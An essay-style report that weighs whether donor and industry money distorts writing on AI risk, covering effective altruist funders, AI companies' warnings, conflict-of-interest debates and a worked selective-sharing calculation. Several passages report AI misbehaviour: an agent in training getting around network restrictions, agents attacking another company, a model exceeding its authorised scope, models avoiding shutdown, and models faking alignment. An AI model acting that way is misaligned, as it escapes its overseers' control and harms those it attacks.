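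Ahmed and colleagues report an event that is a poor test of whether money alone sustained concern about AI risk. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into the field through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt that November. If money alone had sustained the concern, losing such a rich donor should have weakened it, but they found the community "still going strong" afterwards. However, other donors remained, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month.

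Journalists have looked more closely at Washington. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had also given $5.5 million to the RAND Corporation, a think tank highly influential in American policy, for research on risks from advanced AI, according to an extract in Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023).

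These payments are well documented, but the claim that the fellows pushed policymakers to focus on AI catastrophe over other worries is an inference from who paid them and where they worked. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* reports an Open Philanthropy spokesman's reply that the Horizon fellowship, which placed the fellows, was a separate organisation, and that the funder had no say in choosing, training or placing them. That answers a charge of direct control, but a fellowship that depends on one donor could still pick people the donor would like.

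An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Müller and Spielkamp say this demonstrates a direct channel of influence. But Heinrich had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, before Katz arrived, and they do not identify anything Heinrich did differently because of Katz.

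Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has traced grants from effective altruist donors to a long list of organisations. She argues that the apparently broad movement of alarmed experts is largely one network with a few funders. The grant records support her claim about the funders, but they don't show whether the experts would be less alarmed without the money.

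### Which arguments came before the money

Most of the main arguments for AI risk are older than donors' grants, which suggests that donors did not create the case for it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that the danger of machines dominating people would grow as the machines became more efficient. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give a capable AI system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought such arguments together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the year before the Future of Life Institute's first grant programme and the start of Open Philanthropy's work on AI.

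Donors also funded some of the older work. Before 2015, gifts supported both Bostrom's institute at Oxford and MIRI, whose early backers included the investor Peter Thiel, though both organizations were small by today's standards. Only the oldest arguments, such as Wiener's and Good's, came before any donor had an interest in the subject.

In at least one important case, the writing persuaded the donors. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later helped found Open Philanthropy, published a long critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, explaining why he did not recommend donating to it. By 2016 he had publicly changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy had made it a priority. Berger also writes that he was "initially skeptical" of his colleagues' concern and that years of rapid progress in AI changed his expectations.

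The case looks different for the numbers attached to these arguments, because employees of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, wrote some of the most influential estimates. These include Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might transform the world, Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and Tom Davidson's 2023 report on how fast AI might overtake people. Such estimates depend on many judgments for which there is little data, and a shared outlook among colleagues could easily affect those judgments.

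David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in a series of essays called "Exaggerating the Risks" that leading estimates for several kinds of catastrophe go far beyond the evidence. His paper "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" disputes the idea that AI systems would improve themselves at an ever faster rate, partly because good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances. If Thorstad is right, the donors have paid for some bad estimates, but his objections concern the reasoning and would apply equally to unpaid work.

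Thorstad's career also counts against the view that donors tolerate only people who believe in AI risk. He did part of this work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped fund. Open Philanthropy also published his review of Carlsmith's report, in which he put the risk far lower than Carlsmith had.

Much of the experimental research on AI risk was also done after the large grants, including Redwood's work on AI systems that pretend to share their trainers' aims. Who funded an experiment matters less than who funded a forecast, because a sceptical laboratory can often run a similar experiment on the same kind of system.

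### Persuasion, recruitment and exclusion

Critics often fail to distinguish three claims: that money changed researchers' minds, that it brought in more people who already believed AI was a serious risk, and that it kept those who disagreed from being heard.

There is little evidence that grants have changed minds. The high share of MATS alumni who stay in AI safety does not by itself show that the programme changed their views, because most people who apply are already worried about AI. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should have begun with similar views.

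Donors' money has almost certainly increased the number of believers in AI risk who write about it, and the donors say so with pride. One programme grew from five fellows to cohorts of around 100, which increased the number of people writing about AI risk even if it changed nobody's opinion. The number of papers, institutes or signatures is therefore weak evidence that the danger is real. It is not evidence against the danger either, because donors who had found a real and neglected threat would have hired people in the same way.

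A long list of funders can give a false impression of independent support. Forethought, a group that researches the transition to advanced AI, tells prospective donors in its *2025 Fundraiser* that Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy givers, have endorsed it. If other donors rely on those endorsements, several grants may reflect only one or two judgments of the group's work.

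The claim that money has kept critics from being heard is the most serious of the three, and the evidence for it is mixed. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who published a critique of research on existential risk in 2021, wrote that they had lost friends and mentors over the paper. The disagreements were partly about whether donors might stop funding them and their institutions. Fear of losing a grant can silence people even if no donor makes a threat. But Cremer and Kemp did publish, and their account does not show that a donor punished them for it. Tobacco companies had much more direct control over research, since their lawyers vetted proposals.

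Some donors have paid for disagreement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on its views about AI risk, and one winner argued that AI systems are very unlikely to deceive their trainers by default. Tallinn's 2025 round had a separate panel for fairness, a common concern in AI ethics, and that panel helped fund a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University. It recommended $1.8 million, less than the $2 million to $4 million planned, while the other two panels exceeded their targets.

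Critics of AI risk writing also have donors. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, is one of the best-known opponents of the focus on extinction. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave more than $75 million for AI projects in 2025, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025), but much of that money goes to practical uses such as advice for farmers. Judging by these examples, critics can raise money, but not on Coefficient Giving's scale.

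The donors may also have excluded people more alarmed than themselves. After the Politico report, a commenter in the forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* cited a complaint by the campaigner Holly Elmore. She had written that many effective altruist institutions did not want to fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they feared losing influence. If she was right, the literature of that period covered only part of the range of worried opinion, so the problem was not simply that it was too worried.

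### Open books and unpaid alarm

Defenders of the donors point out that anyone can look up the grants. Open Philanthropy listed recipients, purposes and amounts in a public database, so Fortune (2023) went too far in calling the funder's influence in Washington covert. The tobacco companies' Center for Indoor Air Research, by contrast, hid its backers. But disclosure of AI safety funding also has gaps. The funder bulletin could not find a total for Coefficient Giving's unpublished AI safety grants. Public First Action, the group behind the super PACs that opposed Leading the Future, passed them at least $5.5 million from donors it would not name, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

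The Tarbell Center, one of Tallinn's grantees, publishes Transformer, so in this case an outlet with donor support criticised its own side. Transformer also ran *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which warns that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities may have given up some of academia's strengths. Readers can use published grants to discount a report for its funding, but disclosure doesn't make up for research that was never funded.

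Another reply is that people who never needed donors' money share the concern. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His reputation and income did not depend on donors. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, is a less clear example, because Open Philanthropy funded safety research at his Montreal institute from 2017.

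Some employees have given up money to warn about AI. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose his shares by refusing. It is hard to believe that either was saying what he was paid to say. But Kokotajlo had worked for donor-funded research groups before he joined OpenAI, and he now leads the AI Futures Project, which received the largest award in Tallinn's 2025 round.

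## The view that warnings of catastrophe serve the AI companies

Coxon and Kokotajlo gave up money to warn about AI. The companies they left also warn about it, and have since become extremely valuable. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, trading briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of the "very real risks" of AI before ringing the opening bell, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). Some critics think such warnings helped make the companies so valuable.

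### How warnings could pay

An AI company, unlike a cigarette company, might gain by calling its product deadly, because a system that could end civilisation would also have to be very capable. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that talk of superintelligence justifies valuations that the companies' finances could not. Investors who believe that a firm is building "humanity's last invention" may stop asking when it will make a steady profit.

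Warnings of catastrophe may also draw attention away from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts the AI companies with older industries. Tobacco executives asked for more evidence of harm, and the nuclear industry always played down either the chance of an accident or its size. AI executives, he writes, instead point to a possible future disaster, which makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, notes that technology companies also still dispute evidence of harm. In a trial over addictive design in early 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against the companies' products was too weak. Google owns YouTube, and the head of Google's AI laboratory had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

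The last part of the argument is that warnings of catastrophe can help AI companies shape regulation. If only the people who build AI understand the danger, politicians will turn to them for advice and may let them police themselves. Or politicians may write rules that only large firms can afford to follow. A compliance programme costing $10 million a year would be a minor expense for Anthropic but could put a start-up out of business. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an industry gets the state to regulate in its favour. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pigman's *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (2026).

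Sacks and Kayser-Bril agree that the warnings are self-serving, but Kayser-Bril thinks they are meant to keep regulation away and Sacks thinks they are meant to bring it in. Both could be right about different rules, since a company might want a licence requirement for powerful models and no new law on discrimination. But a critic has to say in advance which rules the warnings should produce, because if a voluntary code and a binding law both count as proof of the strategy, no event could contradict the theory.

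Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law the companies disliked, and that none of those executives paused. However, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have found an equivalent of the Plaza Hotel meeting. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

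The contrast with tobacco and nuclear power can also count against him. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe that executives in dangerous industries have typically minimised the risks. If denial was profitable for so many companies, it would be odd for AI companies to find warnings more profitable. Some AI companies do play down the risks. Nick Clegg, as Meta's president of global affairs, complained about speculative predictions and said that current problems deserved full attention. Critics of the industry likewise argue that warnings of catastrophe distract from current problems.

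### Who pays, and what they own

Anthropic (2026) announced in February that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, the group behind the super PACs that opposed Leading the Future. It gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic says the group cannot use either gift to influence any candidate's election. This condition limits the group less than it appears to, because money for public education can free other donations for campaigns. Bloomberg Government linked the company to the elections in the headline of a February report on the group's support for Alex Bores, *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

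Most of Public First Action's early money came from donors other than Anthropic. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The group keeps most of its donors secret, but its super PACs have to name theirs, and Transformer identified six people who had given to them directly. They included Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, and Peter Lofgren, a researcher there. The largest donor of the six, Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 and said he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the unnamed donors own shares in Anthropic. Leading the Future is more open about its donors. Its super PAC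 names all of them, but its offshoot Build American AI does not.

If Public First Action succeeded, Anthropic could face more regulation itself. In February the company asked for transparency rules covering only the developers of the most powerful models, and said that good policy meant "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". In July it asked for fines and for a government power to slow or block the release of dangerous models. The exemption for smaller firms weakens the simplest version of Sacks's charge, because a start-up would face no new costs until it came close to competing with Anthropic.

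Other requests would help Anthropic more directly by holding back its competitors, whether or not they also improved national security. The company wants tighter limits on exports of advanced chips and measures against illicit distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers.

The capture theory does not easily explain why Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, helps to pay for the campaign against state AI laws. OpenAI could comply with those laws far more easily than a start-up could, so if Brockman thought they would protect it from competition, he would have reason to support them. The theory explains venture capitalists better. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many young companies, so it has reason to oppose rules that favour established ones.

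Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn led its $124 million funding round in May 2021, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, and its value on the stock market then rose to roughly double that. New stock issues reduce early investors' percentage stakes, and it is not clear how much either man still holds or has given away, but any shares they kept have become far more valuable.

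Some of the donors who pay for AI risk writing have a conflict of interest, and one AI company pays for advocacy itself. But these donors often fund work that goes against their financial interest. Tallinn's fund, for example, supports MIRI, whose leaders want to stop companies like Anthropic from building superintelligence. If they succeeded, his Anthropic shares would lose much of their value. A stake in Anthropic is more likely to bias a donor on narrower questions, such as whether a company that worries about safety should be racing at all, or whether Anthropic's safety reports deserve more trust than OpenAI's.

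These ties will probably become closer. Six of the founders own between 240 and 244 million shares each, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO*. Each holding was worth about $27 billion at the opening price. Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares to charity, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company gives them special votes roughly in proportion to their pledges. If much of this money goes to AI safety, research institutes will depend on the share price of a company whose safety claims they are supposed to check.

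### Do the companies act as if warnings pay?

AI executives discourage their staff from spreading alarm, according to Mowshowitz, though they should want the opposite if alarm were good for business. He offers this as a rebuttal to people who call the warnings marketing. When Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, released interviews about extinction risk with people from AI companies, most of the speakers were former employees. Mowshowitz attributes this to cultural pressure on current staff and sometimes a lack of permission, "especially when they work at Anthropic". Swoboda and colleagues cite stronger evidence, a 2024 complaint to the American financial regulator in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's staff agreements restricted them from reporting safety risks.

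This rules out the crude idea that any alarm helps the company, but a firm that profits from its chief executive's warnings could still want to stop junior staff from issuing their own. An essay by Amodei presents Anthropic as the responsible builder of a dangerous technology, while a resignation letter suggests that it isn't responsible enough. Mowshowitz is also worried about AI risk himself, and his account of pressure inside the companies is a general impression rather than a count.

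Anthropic also warned of catastrophe in its prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors before selling shares. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, a draft had about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business. The public version had about 94 pages on risks, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. These risks included models that try to avoid being shut down and an accident so costly that no insurer would cover it. But companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding one.

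Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI as a fairly ordinary one. In his reading, the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. If warnings of extinction raised valuations, Anthropic would have had reason to stress them to investors, but it toned them down. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* likewise notes that the heads of AI companies had gone quiet about superintelligence, though their research had not changed much. Companies would be unlikely to drop such talk if it were helping them sell.

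Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview fits the marketing theory better. In April 2026 the company gave the model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. In July it cited the model's discovery of thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in every major operating system and browser, as a reason for new laws. These findings are also strong advertising for the model, but if it did find those flaws, both the warning and the advertisement are accurate. Restricting access also meant turning away customers, at least for a time.

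OpenAI accepted more obvious setbacks in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that prepares its newest models for release. According to its own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

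A company that saw danger only as a selling point would have released the model. However, OpenAI had reasons to stop that had nothing to do with extinction. Its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. A legal group sued over the attack, California's attorney general served a subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating. Executives in that position might pause because they feared another break-in or more legal trouble. The pauses show that OpenAI took the risk of near-term misbehaviour seriously enough to lose time over it, but they are weak evidence of what its leaders believe about human extinction.

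Anthropic has also suffered for some of its positions. Financial Express reports that, according to the company's filing, the Trump administration moved to restrict its government business after it opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In September an appeals court upheld the government's decision to designate the company a supply-chain risk. This is evidence that Anthropic's leaders are willing to lose business over a principle, though the principle concerned how governments use AI, not whether AI might escape control.

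Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, against $2.5 billion a year earlier. In late September OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (September 2026). Warnings clearly have not ruined either company, but that doesn't show that they produced the growth, and Anthropic's figures give some reason to doubt that they did. Its growth slowed between July and September, the same quarter in which Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", his call for the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth to customers' complaints about Anthropic's models and the strength of OpenAI's, which suggests that customers were buying on quality.

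The essay also shows that a company can issue a warning while giving up little. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, later the same month. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing, when he promised to pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A delay that made Anthropic lose customers would be better evidence than either document.

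The critics can also cite the White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press wrote in its headline that the companies had agreed to "self-police". O'Sullivan and Kayser-Bril would expect warnings to lead to this kind of arrangement. But two months earlier Anthropic had asked for a law that would let the government block its products. It risked little by asking, since Congress seems unlikely to agree, and the state laws it has supported mainly require transparency, which a company with a large safety staff can provide fairly easily.

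### Have the warnings crowded out present harms?

This part of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because a company could benefit from distraction without intending it. Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into steps. Discussion of extinction is supposed to increase investment, let executives dominate the debate, allow companies to steer it towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. These effects would then leave less attention for the harms AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for most of the steps. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear does. One of the group, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so their findings need the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

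For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All of them then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and serious those outcomes were.

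Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not make them consistently less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which they thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. But in the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The difference did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger.

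Reading five headlines in one sitting is a weak imitation of years of news coverage. A person filling in a questionnaire can also rate every danger highly, but a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people relate to chatbots, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

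Laws and executive orders offer mixed evidence on the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues note that Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. They add that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan grants that the order mentioned such harms but says its strongest requirements applied to developers of very large future models. He is right that mentioning a harm doesn't require anyone to act on it. However, President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, which ended its protections against both present and future harms.

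O'Sullivan's case is stronger in Britain, where the government built its main AI body around extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that Britain's 2023 summit naturally concentrated on global dangers, as a climate summit concentrates on warming. That explains the summit's agenda, but not why the government chose the same focus for a permanent national institute. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real, since work such as cleaning biased or abusive text out of training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

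Work on present harms still receives funding. Ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for it in November 2023, when talk of extinction was at its height. Donors have put much more into AI safety since then, but most of that came from people who already cared about catastrophe. There is little reason to think they would otherwise have funded research on discrimination.

Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union. Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the companies' warning about extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American firms had designed. He adds that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The Act still became law in 2024 with its rules on present uses such as hiring and policing. The Commission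 did not propose its main package of delays until November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

That package took effect in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, but it also banned AI-generated intimate imagery, which already harms people. European companies had asked for the delay because they found the rules costly and unclear, an argument that doesn't depend on warnings of extinction.

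## The view that who paid is no test of an argument

Some sceptics have industry backers, many AI risk writers have donors, and Anthropic has shareholders, so anyone can find a reason to distrust much of the writing on AI risk. Others reply that none of this bears on whether AI is dangerous. When I. J. Good argued for an intelligence explosion in 1965, either his premises were true and the conclusion followed, or he made a mistake somewhere that a list of his employers would not help anyone find.

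Logicians call judging a claim by its origin the *genetic fallacy*, which a University of Groningen textbook describes as confusing the source of a claim with its justification. German scientists were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer, and Hitler gave his own money to an institute for research on the dangers of tobacco, according to Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021). When Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry quickly brought up the Nazi precedent. But anyone who rejected the research because Hitler had helped pay for it would have been wrong about cigarettes.

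Defenders of industry-funded science often use this argument. Genetic Literacy Project's *Does industry funding corrupt science?*, on an advocacy site, calls the appeal to funding "the shill gambit". It quotes the economist Ludwig von Mises, who held that the proof of a theory is "in its reasoning, not in its sponsorship", and adds that Isaac Newton had patrons too. RealClearHealth's *Does Industry Funding Corrupt Science?* (2026) makes the same complaint. An essay from AIER, a free-market think tank, objects that critics use funding as an excuse not to read the research.

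That objection is often fair, but the essay also denies that money buys research or that it matters where the money comes from. This is an empirical claim about how researchers and sponsors behave, and studies of sponsored research in several fields suggest it is wrong.

### What a reader can check

The Logic of Science's *The genetic fallacy* (2016) argues that attacking a source is fallacious only when the source has no bearing on whether the claim is true or trustworthy. Its example is a prosecution's expert witness who turns out to have no qualifications, which the defence can point out without committing a fallacy. Jurors usually can't repeat the expert's tests, so they have to decide whether to trust the expert.

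The philosopher Thomas Scanlon describes a similar dependence in a parable about a monarch who has no time for research and hires a counsellor to do it. It would be irrational for the monarch to pressure the counsellor, having hired him for his honest opinion. In Callender's version, in *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?*, there are many counsellors, and outsiders offer to pay some of them. The monarch is tempted because more money means more reports, but also has reason to worry. If the monarch could check every report in full, the offer would be less worrying, but there would also be less need for counsellors.

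People who read about AI risk can check an argument that an author has written out, but they can't check data that the author withheld. They may not think of an objection that the author left out, and they are even less likely to notice a question that nobody asked. Unpaid authors leave things out too, but knowing who paid helps readers guess what might be missing.

Knowing who paid for an argument does not show that anything is missing from it. Reutlinger (2020), a philosopher of science, says that a study suffers from sponsorship bias only if a financially interested sponsor paid for it and its result is significantly and systematically wrong. Naming the sponsor therefore establishes only the first condition. Reutlinger's definition also excludes donors who support a cause but have no financial interest in it, though the work they fund can leave out just as much.

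### The open letter and the replies to it

In July 2026 philosophers argued about whether their field needs rules about funding, given that they publish their reasoning in full. An open letter by O'Connor and Callender, philosophers of science at two University of California campuses, asks philosophy journals to make authors disclose conflicts of interest. O'Connor told *Science* that ties between philosophy and industry had grown greatly in five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, now employ philosophers, as The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* describes.

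The letter's list of interests, reproduced in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest*, includes jobs, consulting, grants and investments, but also unpaid work, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees. More than 200 people had signed by mid-July, including Naomi Oreskes, a historian known for her work on the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, according to *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系* (许, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper. Anna Alexandrova of Cambridge, who supports the letter, told reporters that some philosophers would find it hard to accept that money could influence their field, because they think of philosophy as pure. But Daily Nous' *Private Money in Political Philosophy* points out that at least some donors must think philosophy affects the world, or they would not pay for it.

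Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, replied in Open Questions' *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*. He accepts the main request and clearly explains why a sound argument can still mislead. A grant from Anthropic can't make a sound argument unsound. But its recipient might discuss weak objections at length and dismiss strong ones in a few sentences, or draw a stronger conclusion than the premises allow. Readers can evaluate the argument in front of them, but Kumar says these choices "aren't visible on the page". A company can also fund authors whose sincere conclusions suit it, without influencing what they write.

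Kumar disagrees with O'Connor and Callender about where the distortion comes from. He blames the field's lean against AI partly on journals and grant committees, which reward philosophers for finding problems. Academics also have personal reasons to dislike a technology that makes their teaching harder and may lower their status. He gives no count, so the size of the imbalance is his impression. A journal editor who commented on Open Questions offered some support. Of nearly a dozen submissions that read as if AI had written them, the largest group argued that relying on AI damages human knowledge, a position an AI company seems unlikely to fund.

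Kumar also thinks foundations steer philosophy more than technology companies do. His example is the Mellon Foundation, which dominates funding for the humanities in America and decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grants. Mich Ciurria's *UnKoch My Philosophy Department* argues that specific projects funded by the Koch Foundation show a right-wing bias. Kumar discloses that the John Templeton Foundation helped pay for his own essay. O'Connor and Callender had mentioned all three foundations, along with Open Philanthropy, as examples of the private money that philosophers accept without settled rules.

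One commenter on Kumar's essay objected that Mellon rewards a topic and leaves the conclusion to the researcher, and that most grants would be suspect if choosing a topic were enough to make research suspect. The answer was that some conclusions don't fit the topic, since nobody advances social justice, as Mellon understands it, by arguing that capitalism makes people freer and better off. Both points apply to Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety, which do not prescribe a conclusion but offer little to someone who doubts the danger.

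Callender replied that a small paid minority had been enough for tobacco. He pointed to the outsized effect of industry-funded work in Congress, local commissions, testimony and the press, where few people had time to follow the arguments. A legislator may learn only that experts disagree, even when a philosopher who read the paid paper could find its flaw. Kumar answered that he had been replying only to the idea that company money was flooding the field, and that he still thought career incentives mattered more.

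They are partly talking about different audiences, and both could be right. The tobacco companies needed only to make a question look open, which a few experts can do. But AI risk writers usually want governments to take costly action, which requires much wider agreement, so a small paid minority would probably help them less than it helped the tobacco companies.

Patrick Lin, another philosopher, signed the letter but noted in the discussion under the O'Connor and Callender post that someone could make a similar case for disclosing religious and political affiliations. O'Connor replied that industry is different, because a company involved in research is often protecting a dangerous product. Lin answered that churches and political parties sometimes protect dangerous things too, and that the journal *Science* already asks for disclosure of personal beliefs that might interfere with unbiased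 publication. His point matters for AI risk writing because readers could learn from a list of grants and jobs that a donor had funded an author, but not that the author had believed in the danger for ten years before applying for the money.

### Ten reports, three of them public

Suppose a payer commissions ten reports on the claim that AI will be able to do most office work within ten years. Each report supports the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the others. The reports are honest, but each is fairly weak evidence. Before reading them, a reader thinks the claim has a 50 percent chance of being true.

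If the reader draws three reports at random and all three are favourable, that is decent evidence for the claim. The chance of this result is 0.6³, or 0.216, if the claim is true and 0.4³, or 0.064, if it is false. By Bayes's rule, the reader multiplies the odds by the ratio of these chances, about 3.4, so even odds become 3.4 to 1, or about 77 percent.

Now suppose that the payer chooses the reports. It releases three favourable ones whenever it has them and keeps the other seven. The reader may be holding exactly the same three documents as before, but they now show only that at least three of the ten were favourable. That was likely whether or not the claim is true. To see how likely, start with the chance that the payer gets fewer than three:

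| Favourable reports out of ten | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4¹⁰ = 0.00010 | 0.6¹⁰ = 0.00605 |
| One | 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ = 0.00157 | 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ = 0.04031 |
| Two | 45 × 0.6² × 0.4⁸ = 0.01062 | 45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸ = 0.12093 |
| Fewer than three (sum) | 0.01229 | 0.16729 |
| Three or more (1 minus the sum) | 0.98771 | 0.83271 |

(The 10 and the 45 are the numbers of ways to pick one report and two reports from ten.) The payer can release three favourable reports almost 99 percent of the time if the claim is true and 83 percent of the time if it is false. Dividing 0.98771 by 0.83271 gives 1.19, so even odds become 1.19 to 1. A reader who starts at 50 percent should therefore move to 54 percent rather than 77 percent.

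The payer here has used *selective sharing*, which means passing on only the results that favour one side. All of those results are genuine, so nobody has lied to the reader. The payer's motive doesn't affect the calculation, so a company protecting its sales and a donor trying to save the world would shift the odds by the same 1.19 if they followed the same rule about what to share.

The reader should discount the three reports but has no reason to believe the opposite of what they say. The ratio is small but still above 1, because a payer is a little more likely to have three favourable reports when the claim is true. If the payer released nothing, the reader could infer that it had fewer than three favourable reports, and the probability that the claim is true would fall from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If all ten reports came out and only three were favourable, it would fall to about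 16 percent. A person who concludes from three paid reports that the claim must be false is assuming that the other seven were unfavourable.

How much to discount the reports depends on how many the payer commissioned, which readers often don't know. The same three favourable reports would raise the probability to 68 percent if the payer had ordered five, but would leave it barely above 50 percent if the payer had ordered twenty.

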